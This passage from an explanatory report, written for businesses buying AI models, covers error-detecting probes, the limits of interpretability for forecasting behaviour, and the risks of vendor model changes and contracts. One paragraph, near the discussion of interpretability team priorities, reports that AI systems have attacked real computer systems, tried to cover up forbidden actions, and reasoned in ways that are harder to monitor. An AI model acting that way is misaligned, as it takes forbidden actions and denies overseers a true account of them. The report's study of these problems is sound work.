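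Probes sometimes transfer much better between related tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school word problems did nearly as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems. But a probe doesn't necessarily transfer well between two tasks that share a name, such as summarization. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect unsupported statements and then applied them to a second dataset. There, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although the training data had included summaries. An insurer therefore can't assume that a probe trained on summaries of motor claims will work on summaries of medical reports.

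Probes trained on a wider range of cases do better on unseen datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised scores on unseen ones by 23 to 42 points for the three models whose gains the paper lists.

One proposed explanation is that models represent correctness differently for different tasks, so the directions that separate right from wrong differ too. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), in which case a score along one is generally little help in predicting the score along the other. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions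 for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA in five models. Most of the cosines were below 0.17 and none exceeded about 0.31, so they concluded that models keep separate, nearly orthogonal directions for different kinds of correctness.

The angle between two directions is only a rough guide to whether a probe will transfer. In one model where every cosine between directions was below 0.16, choosing biology answers with the direction from science questions was still about 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them with the model's own probabilities. Other tasks fit the theory better. Across the three smallest models, the science direction beat the model's probabilities by only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself beat them by 38 to 45. A probe trained on ordinary factual questions may therefore miss errors that come from popular misconceptions.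 On a test of choosing the most natural ending for a passage, the science direction did 11 to 27 points worse than the probabilities.

A buyer can test how well a probe works on types of case it wasn't trained on. If the buyer has five types of case, it can train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each type has been left out once. The lowest of the five scores is a better guide to how the probe will perform on a new type of case than its average score on familiar ones.

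### What a buyer needs, and when a probe is worth the trouble

A firm can read a model's activations only if the model is open and the firm runs it, or if the vendor helps. A vendor could run the probe on its own servers and return a score with each answer, without revealing the model's weights. If the vendor won't help, the firm needs to use an open model as a stand-in.

Training a probe also requires cases with known results. Cencerrado and colleagues got useful probes from as few as 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 were enough to match a probe trained on 48,540. But they chose question sets that the models got wrong fairly often. A model that misreads 4% of invoices will make only about six errors in 160, which is too few to train a probe on. To collect 80 errors, the firm would have to grade about 2,000 invoices.

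The probe may stop working when the vendor releases a new version of the model, because different weights can produce different activations for the same invoice. Kirin found that probes for ranking finished answers worked almost as well on closely related versions of one model without retraining, but a buyer can't count on an update being that small. The safe course is to run the labelled cases through the new version, grade the results and refit the probe. If the firm reads activations from a stand-in model, the activations stay the same and only the grades change, but the firm still has to grade the new version's results.

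This effort is most likely to be worthwhile when the firm's cases vary more than its labelled examples do, since the text assessors in Cencerrado and colleagues' study lost more accuracy than the probes did on new kinds of question. A probe also helps when the firm wants to decide whether to use a model before paying for its answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose between cheap and expensive models for each mathematics problem. On one benchmark, this method matched the best model's accuracy of 92% at about 70% lower cost.

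An outside assessor is the better choice when the firm has plenty of labelled cases just like its future work, or useful information that isn't in the document. A probe also adds less once the model has produced its answers. Kirin found that when four finished answers to each question could be compared, an early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept.

Even a good probe can only pick out suspicious cases. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a probe ranks them with an AUROC of 0.881, as Di Cicco's did on programming tasks. If the scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width and staff check the 200 cases with the lowest scores, they will find about 72 of the 100 errors. The other 28 remain among the 800 unchecked cases, an error rate of 3.5%. That is much lower than the original 10%, but a firm that can tolerate only 1% still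 can't use the model without more checking.

The 3.5% figure also holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. A probe scores every case, including kinds missing from its training data, and a high score on an unfamiliar form may mean only that none of the patterns it learned are present. Its training labels also treat a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong account as the same kind of error. The firm therefore still has to grade a sample of the cases the probe passes before approving a use.

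## Whether explaining a model's mechanisms can forecast its behaviour on new tasks

A probe is little use on a kind of form missing from its training data. Someone who knew how the model processes forms could do better, because they could work out what it would do with a new kind. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to supply this knowledge by identifying a network's internal parts and how they interact.

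Suppose researchers showed that a model finds the total on an invoice by picking the largest number on the page. A buyer could then predict the model's errors without a trial. It would fail whenever a customer number was larger than the total, so if 3% of the buyer's invoices were like that, it would misread about 3% of the buyer's invoices.

Nobody can yet explain in this way how a commercial model does a whole job. Before relying on such an explanation, a buyer would need to know that the model really uses the mechanism, that the researchers left out nothing important to the job, and that the mechanism works the same way on new inputs. If a buyer is 80% sure of each of these, and the doubts are independent, the buyer should be only about 51% sure of all three.

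### Neurons, features and circuits

In the small transformer described at the start, each block expands each list to 1,536 numbers, each the activation of one neuron, before shrinking it again. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. Some neurons have an obvious function, such as responding to mentions of the Titanic. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. A famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

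The leading explanation has been superposition. On this theory, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and unrelated concepts share neurons if they don't interfere with each other. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them. They call a separated concept a feature.

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It converts a list h of activations into a longer list f of features, then tries to rebuild h from f. In a common version,

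f = max(0, A·h + a)

rebuilt h = B·f + b,

where A and B are tables of weights and a and b are lists of constants. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

(squared difference between h and rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the features).

The left-hand term rewards accuracy, and the right-hand term pushes most features to zero so that only a few are active at once. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to Portuguese and another to amounts of money.

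A circuit is a group of neurons or features that together produce a piece of behaviour. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces a circuit for questions like this, in which small sets of neurons handle separate steps, such as mapping a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations can change the model's answer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

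Researchers usually check a circuit by altering it, for example by removing or flattening part of it (ablation) or pushing the activations towards a chosen feature (steering). If the output changes as expected, the altered part has a causal role. But a buyer will use the model unaltered and needs to know what it will do when the input changes.

### Whether the mechanism is real

Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is similar to one in a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance results.

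A model has so many parts that some will seem linked to its errors by chance. If a researcher checked 10,000 features for a link with misread invoices and accepted any link that chance would produce one time in 1,000, about ten features would pass even if none were related to the errors.

Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. A developer who offers a buyer an explanation could at least show that the same method finds nothing comparable in an untrained copy of the network. This test matters less for a probe that only forecasts errors, because the buyer can compare its forecasts with results on new cases, which isn't possible for an explanation that makes no forecast.

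A real pattern can still have more than one explanation. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. In the model's training texts, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and no sentence from those texts can show which. If it detects doctors, the model will wrongly use the masculine form for women who are doctors.

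Lee and colleagues find that many of the features researchers propose are ambiguous in practice. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

In the Sieve project, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on programming code and found features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Strengthening those features improved the model's results on problems that required regular expressions. However, people already knew about this weakness, and repairing a known weakness is easier than discovering one.

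### Whether the explanation leaves anything important out

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and whatever it misses is absent from any explanation based on its features. Researchers can measure this gap by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and testing how well it still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a series of forum posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that doing this at a single layer usually made a model as poor at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Tracing a circuit can require autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. The estimate is more than two years old, and newer autoencoders may do better.

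The damage is easy to underestimate because papers usually report it as a change in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. As a model improves, reducing its loss by the same amount takes more computing. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

A more recent result needs the same care. According to the pseudonymous forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss was 2.0, of which 1.7 was unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and that the avoidable part halves with each hundredfold increase in training computing. A 2.9% rise would add 0.058, raising the avoidable part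 from 0.30 to about 0.36. The model would then be about as good as one trained with a third of the computing.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it has the same weakness as a benchmark score. If a group of neurons matters only for Portuguese invoices, leaving it out will hardly affect the loss on a general sample of text. To test an explanation for a firm that processes these invoices, the developer should keep only the parts of the model that the explanation covers, run this reduced model on the firm's invoices, and see how often its answers match those of the full model.

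### Whether the mechanism works the same way on new inputs

Sparse autoencoders depend on their training text. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature linked to a model's refusals, but the feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. A firm makes a similar change when it tests a model in a chat window and then uses it to process documents in bulk.

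In a March 2025 progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were missing from the training examples. Simple probes on the raw activations did almost perfectly, while probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

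*Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on Stanford University's website, notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a test of how well researchers can detect concepts inside a model and steer its output. By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from what it called ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it said it would instead try to solve practical safety problems directly and measure its progress with experiments.

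Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. This doesn't conflict with DeepMind's results, because a tool can help researchers think of explanations even if its features are a poor basis for the forecasts a buyer wants.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation could become a form of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (the same mechanism turns up again under different conditions) and predictive of failures that nobody has yet seen. For example, the claim that a model picks the largest number on an invoice is falsifiable, because anyone can add a larger number and see whether the answer changes.

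Explaining a model's mechanisms could help forecast its behaviour because two models with the same benchmark score can work very differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut. In one well-known case, models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and many did well when shown only one of the two. Interpretation might have revealed this shortcut directly, but researchers found it by hiding a sentence, which requires no access to the model's internals. The case for interpretation therefore rests on shortcuts that nobody would think to test for. Lee and colleagues accept that current interpretation methods often fall short of their standards.

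### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence that examining a network's internals can predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the correct label for every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

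| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Training |
| `()))` | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `))((` | Valid | Invalid | Final test only |

The networks had one to three layers and roughly 50,000 to 150,000 weights. They differed in their training settings, random starting weights and the order of their training data. All of them labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds correctly, so they looked alike on an ordinary test. But on the unfamiliar kind, some consistently followed the counting rule, while others mostly followed the nesting rule.

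Another 18 networks applied a cruder rule to the unfamiliar strings, calling a string valid if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for the familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early stage of training. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect in a developer's tests can determine the network's answers when the inputs change.

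To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads, which make comparisons in parallel within each layer. At the end of a string, some heads gave more weight either to the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones or to all the other positions. Either pattern separates positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. The researchers checked for such heads using only familiar strings, and predicted that a network with at least one would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

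They tested this on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as following the nesting rule if it applied the rule to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of the networks with such a head, 96% followed the rule. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

The researchers also tested whether a predictor fitted on some of the 270 networks worked on others. One version used whether a network had the head, another used five general statistics about attention, and a third used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives the AUROCs.

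| Information used | Other networks with a similar mix of settings | Networks with a new combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had data on networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave a better forecast than the attention patterns did. When the combination of settings was new, they were hardly better than guessing, but the attention patterns still helped. A buyer considering a vendor's latest model is usually closer to the second situation, because the vendor has probably changed how it trains its models.

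A second experiment used 79 larger networks, each with about 19 million weights, trained to turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Moving the first auxiliary instead gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training sentences fitted both rules. The presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary was a useful but far from certain predictor that a network would follow the correct rule, with an AUROC of 0.76. The published figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the correct rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it.

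### A good sign that is not the cause

Nesting heads can indicate that a network will follow the nesting rule without helping it do so. Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses networks to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one type of nesting head then followed the rule less often, as expected if the heads carry it out. But networks with the other type followed it more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were just as good a sign of it. In the question experiment, the same change had almost no effect.

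An internal pattern can therefore predict what a network will do without causing it. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers, although nobody thinks hair colour affects pain. A buyer who only wants a forecast can use such a pattern as long as it remains linked to the behaviour, but it is harder to tell when the link will break if the cause is unknown.

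The causal tests on familiar strings were also a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may have had backup mechanisms that were adequate for familiar strings but not for unfamiliar ones. If a developer removes part of a model and sees no change on its own test set, that part may still matter for a customer's cases.

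Other research suggests that causal explanations can help predict a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which features with a causal role predicted errors on new kinds of input better than features without one. They also cite work by Gurnee and others, who studied how a model performs a counting task, predicted a particular failure from its attention patterns, and built an input that produced it. Understanding a mechanism can thus help researchers find a failure, as it did with CLIP and the labelled apple, but it is much harder to establish that there are no other failures.

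There are several reasons why the method of Li and colleagues doesn't yet work for a commercial model:

- They trained hundreds of networks and knew how each one behaved on the unfamiliar strings, whereas a buyer has one model and few comparable ones.
- They knew in advance which two rules were possible. Nobody has a list of the rules a large model might use to answer a complaint.
- They also knew exactly how the new inputs would differ from the old ones, so they knew what pattern to look for.
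- A single attention head usually matters less in a larger network.

Even with a perfect forecast of the rule, the buyer would still have to check its own files to predict the network's accuracy. A network that follows the counting rule fails on every string that is balanced but badly nested, so its accuracy depends on how common those strings are in the files. Checking this takes much less work than grading a model's answers, and that saving would be the main practical benefit of a reliable explanation.

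### Two recent views of large models

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the prospects for understanding large models are much better than most people in the field believe. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including a famous example that Cammarata helped to find, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. The neuron was really responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

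Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that older image model were easy to interpret. When Cammarata changed the network's design, but not its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated things, although the theory of superposition suggests they would.

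For language models, the main evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and calls them poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

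Many neurons seem to detect several things because their original function has broadened. One that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. A researcher who saw the neuron only after these changes might think it combined unrelated things.

If this is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. But the figures are rough. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the share of neurons with a single function depends on how many weak activations the researcher counts and on what qualifies as a single function. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with the company.

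According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

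Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. A researcher can identify a neuron's main function without knowing how the model combines millions of neurons to answer a letter. Even a small circuit could include neurons that nobody understands, since at Cammarata's rates there would be two to four of them in 100 typical neurons. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that the findings are not a full solution.

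Labels that fit a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may also not fit its behaviour on the scanned claims that an insurer cares about. In a post, testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. testingthewaters also recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations.

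Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

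One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to investigate why they did so.

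Lindsey attributes Anthropic's decision to urgent safety work, so it isn't evidence that Cammarata is wrong. A team could believe that full understanding is possible and still have more pressing things to do. The decision matters more to a buyer than the theoretical dispute, because interpretability teams at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have now turned away from seeking the complete account of a model's mechanisms that would be most useful for forecasting its work. A buyer can't use research on hidden misconduct to predict how many invoices an agent will misread, though that research may make the agent safer to use.

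### Who can use these methods now

Developers are in the best position to explain a model's mechanisms because they have its weights, activations and training records. They can use interpretability to investigate failures. If a customer reports that a model misreads letters that begin with a date, the developer may be able to find out whether the model is treating the date as a reference number. If it is, the customer would know to test other letters that begin with numbers.

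A firm that runs an open model can attempt the same thing, and it can now start from existing data. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) reported in November that the site had data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users. The firm could compare the neurons that are active on misread invoices with those that are active on correctly read ones, guess the cause of the errors, and test the guess by editing some invoices. It could also record which neurons or features are active in daily use and have staff review cases with unusual patterns. An unusual pattern suggests that the work has changed, but the answer may still be right, so the firm would need to check how often such cases fail.

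Buyers can also look for a model that its developer designed to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck model, for example, has to first describe a case in terms that experts have chosen, and then make a prediction. Lee and colleagues cite one that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays, and its results improved significantly when experts corrected its descriptions. But the experts' concepts often don't transfer to another task, or even to another dataset for the same task.

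Guide Labs, a startup, applies the idea of interpretability by design to language models. A buyer should look for independent tests of any such product that compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary model on similar work, and that check whether changing a named concept changes the output as the vendor says it will. Readable labels are not enough, since a model might use information that the labels don't cover.

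What a buyer can reasonably request depends on how far the science has got:

| Request | Can a vendor meet it now? |
|---|---|
| An investigation of a failure the buyer has reported | Sometimes, if the vendor has the staff and tools |
| Evidence that the method finds no similar mechanism in an untrained network | Yes, for any explanation the vendor offers |
| A comparison with a simple probe or a test that needs no internal access | Yes |
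| Written predictions about new cases before anyone runs them | Yes, if the explanation is specific enough |
| A full list of the mechanisms the model uses for the buyer's job | No |
| An accuracy figure for the buyer's job worked out from the weights | No |
| Proof that no untested type of case will cause trouble | No |

The written predictions are the most useful of these, because the buyer can check them without understanding the explanation. Suppose that before a trial on 200 new invoices, the vendor uses its explanation to pick the 20 that the model is most likely to misread. The model then misreads 20 invoices, including 16 of the vendor's picks. Picking at random would have found about two, so the vendor seems to know something about where the model fails. The buyer should also ask an experienced clerk to pick 20 from the layout alone. If the clerk finds 15, the explanation has added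 almost nothing to what the buyer could have predicted without it.

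## Handling what cannot be forecast: updates, contracts and insurance

A sound forecast of a model's performance can become outdated because the model may change. Most buyers use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of the vendor or another company. The operator can replace the weights, alter the software around them or retire the model, and often the buyer notices only that the answers are different.

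### How a hosted model changes

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing programs that work exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
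| The same programs, after removing any added text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Most of the apparent collapse in programming performance came from a change of format. The prompt specified code only, but the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Without the marks, the June programs were better than the March ones. In the search test, format counted against the March version instead, because the search program rejected correct answers that weren't in the fixed format it required.

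A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. It examined an early version of the study, which had not removed the formatting marks and had tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 non-primes, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still found a drop from 84% to 51%. The choice of non-primes may explain the difference. The critics left out any with a factor below 30, whereas most of those in the later study had one, so a model that tried only a few small divisors could do well on the later test and badly on the critics' test.

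These models are long obsolete, but the argument still matters to buyers. The essay accepts that a firm whose software breaks gets little comfort from hearing that the model still has the ability and just needs a new prompt.

The medical exam shows why a buyer should compare versions case by case. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. As many as 8% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong, and 4% from wrong to right. A firm that had learned which questions not to give the March version would have had to work that out again for the later one.

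Answers can also get worse when nobody has updated the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's serving systems in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

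The first fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the peak for the same model was 0.18%. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that users' complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback.

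It happened again in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 26 March it made a faulty change to stored data, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April, and says its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Customers who connected to the models directly were unaffected. A firm that subscribes to a finished product therefore has to track changes to the product as well as which model it uses.

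### The same model from different companies

Any company can host an open model, and providers make different choices about speed and cost. Some store the weights at lower numerical precision, and some cut off long answers. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing providers with its own reference installation of the official weights. On a test of tool use, the reference installation of gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some providers' versions scored 22%, because providers convert the model's tool calls in different ways. On hard science questions, the GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

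Epoch AI found an even wider spread for GLM-4.6. The Decoder reports that the best of 15 providers scored around 80% on one science benchmark and the worst scored below 40%.

Firms that use a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models, also may not know which model handles their requests. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways and found that some silently substituted one model for another. A buyer may therefore be paying for a different model from the one it tested.

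### A routine for catching changes

A buyer can't prevent most of these changes but can detect the large ones. The routine has five steps:

1. Pin the version. Ask for a dated version of the model where the vendor offers one, name the provider, and keep the other settings as they were in the trial.
2. Keep a private regression set, a fixed collection of past cases with known answers that the firm runs again whenever something may have changed.
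3. Decide beforehand which results will send the firm back to the old version.
4. Log every failure found in use, with its type of case and its cost, and add the serious ones to the set.
5. Retest before each change, including the firm's own changes to prompts and tools.

Adding known failures makes the set better at catching old problems, but the average score on it is then no longer a fair estimate of accuracy in use, so the firm should use the set only to compare versions. It should also run each case through the whole process, including the software that reads the model's answer. The 2023 programs would then have shown up as failures, and anyone who looked at the output would have seen that a simple fix to the format was better than going back to the old version.

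To set a threshold, the firm needs to know how much the score moves when nothing has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* handles this by repeating each test between 3 and 25 times and calculating a 95% confidence interval from the differences between repeats. A buyer can copy the idea. Suppose five runs of 300 cases give 270, 268, 272, 271 and 269 right answers. The average is 270, and the standard deviation s is about 1.6. The next run should normally fall within

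270 ± 2.78 × s × square root of (1 + 1/5),

or roughly 265 to 275. (The 2.78 is the usual multiplier for five runs.) A score of 262 would therefore be a strong sign that something had changed.

This range is much narrower than the margin of error for forecasting accuracy on future cases, which is about ten cases either way for a score of 270 out of 300. That margin is wider because it includes chance differences in which cases are sampled. A regression set always has the same cases, so only the model's own variation matters.

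An unchanged model will still fall outside the range in about one test in 20. A firm that tests weekly should expect two or three such results a year, and should repeat the test before acting on one. It also needs separate thresholds for costly types of case, because the total can stay within range while results for one of them decline.

Regression tests are poor at finding rare faults. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a run of 300 cases would have included two or three affected requests on average, and the model might have answered those correctly anyway. In the worst hour, the same run would have included about 48. To find rare faults, a firm depends on checking a random sample of its live work and on complaints from the people who use the results.

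A firm without a regression set may also depend on the provider's notices to learn how large a fault is. In the first notice of its 27 October incident report, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue. A firm with a regression set could have measured the effect on its own work that morning.

A firm can go back to an old version of a model only while somebody still runs it. In 2023, OpenAI kept its dated versions for just a few months. Governments can also restrict models, as the Trump administration did to two Anthropic models in 2026 through export controls. A firm that can't pause its work should test a second model in advance, or run an open model on its own machines, where nobody else can change or withdraw it.

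### What a contract can move to the vendor

Testing tells a firm that its model has changed. Its contract determines how much warning it gets and who bears the loss.

| Contract term | What it can give the buyer | What stays with the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Service level | Credits or a refund if the service is down or slow | Wrong answers delivered on time |
| Notice of changes and retirement | Time to retest and to prepare a replacement | Faults the vendor hasn't noticed |
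| Audit rights | Records of changes, and permission to run its own tests | The work of testing, and whatever the tests miss |
| Indemnity | Payment of other people's claims of a named kind, such as copyright | Every kind of claim the clause doesn't name |
| Accuracy warranty | A remedy if the model misses an agreed score on an agreed test | Cases unlike those in the test |

A promise of 99.9% availability allows about nine hours of downtime a year but doesn't cover accuracy, so a model that misread every Portuguese invoice could still meet it. Notice and audit rights are more useful for forecasting. A notice clause should cover changes to default settings and serving software as well as new versions, because two of the three Claude Code problems came from a default and an instruction. The seven-day reporting rule in the American government's new contract clause, described earlier, applies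 only after a change has made the outputs worse, whereas a firm with a regression set would rather have a month's notice before the change.

Standard contracts leave customers with most of the risk from wrong answers. OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer comparable terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Gregory Allen, Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026). The paper cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that vendors typically give no performance warranty. The main exception to the cap is for intellectual property claims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify customers against these, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

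Suppose a firm pays $30,000 a year for a model, and each error that gets through costs $200. The cap would cover 150 errors. In the earlier example of selective review, 12 errors got through in every 1,000 cases, so the firm would reach the cap after 12,500 cases. Even this coverage assumes the vendor is liable for ordinary misreadings, which is doubtful if it never promised accuracy.

Vendors have understandable reasons for not promising how well a model will do a buyer's task. They haven't seen the buyer's cases, and the buyer chooses the prompt, the documents and the kinds of work. The possible loss is also unrelated to the price, since an answer that costs a fraction of a cent can send $40,000 to the wrong account. One bad update could breach the warranty for thousands of customers on the same day. Allen's paper acknowledges that developers who can't price their own risks can hardly take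 on their customers' as well. But it also reports that large firms accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because only a handful of companies sell the leading models.

A narrower promise is easier to give. A vendor might warrant that a fixed version will get at least 95% of 500 sealed test cases right, and let the buyer cancel the contract if it doesn't. The buyer probably wouldn't be compensated for the errors, though. A company that sells a finished invoice reader may be more willing to agree to these terms than the developer of the underlying model, because it has fixed the prompt and tested the product on invoices.

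### AI exclusions in business insurance

When a contract leaves a risk with the buyer, the buyer usually tries to insure it. The insurer's response shows whether an outsider with money at stake thinks it can forecast the losses.

Until recently, insurers seldom asked about AI. Policies written before generative AI became common neither mentioned nor excluded it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A cyber policy might cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology company's errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, might cover a software failure.

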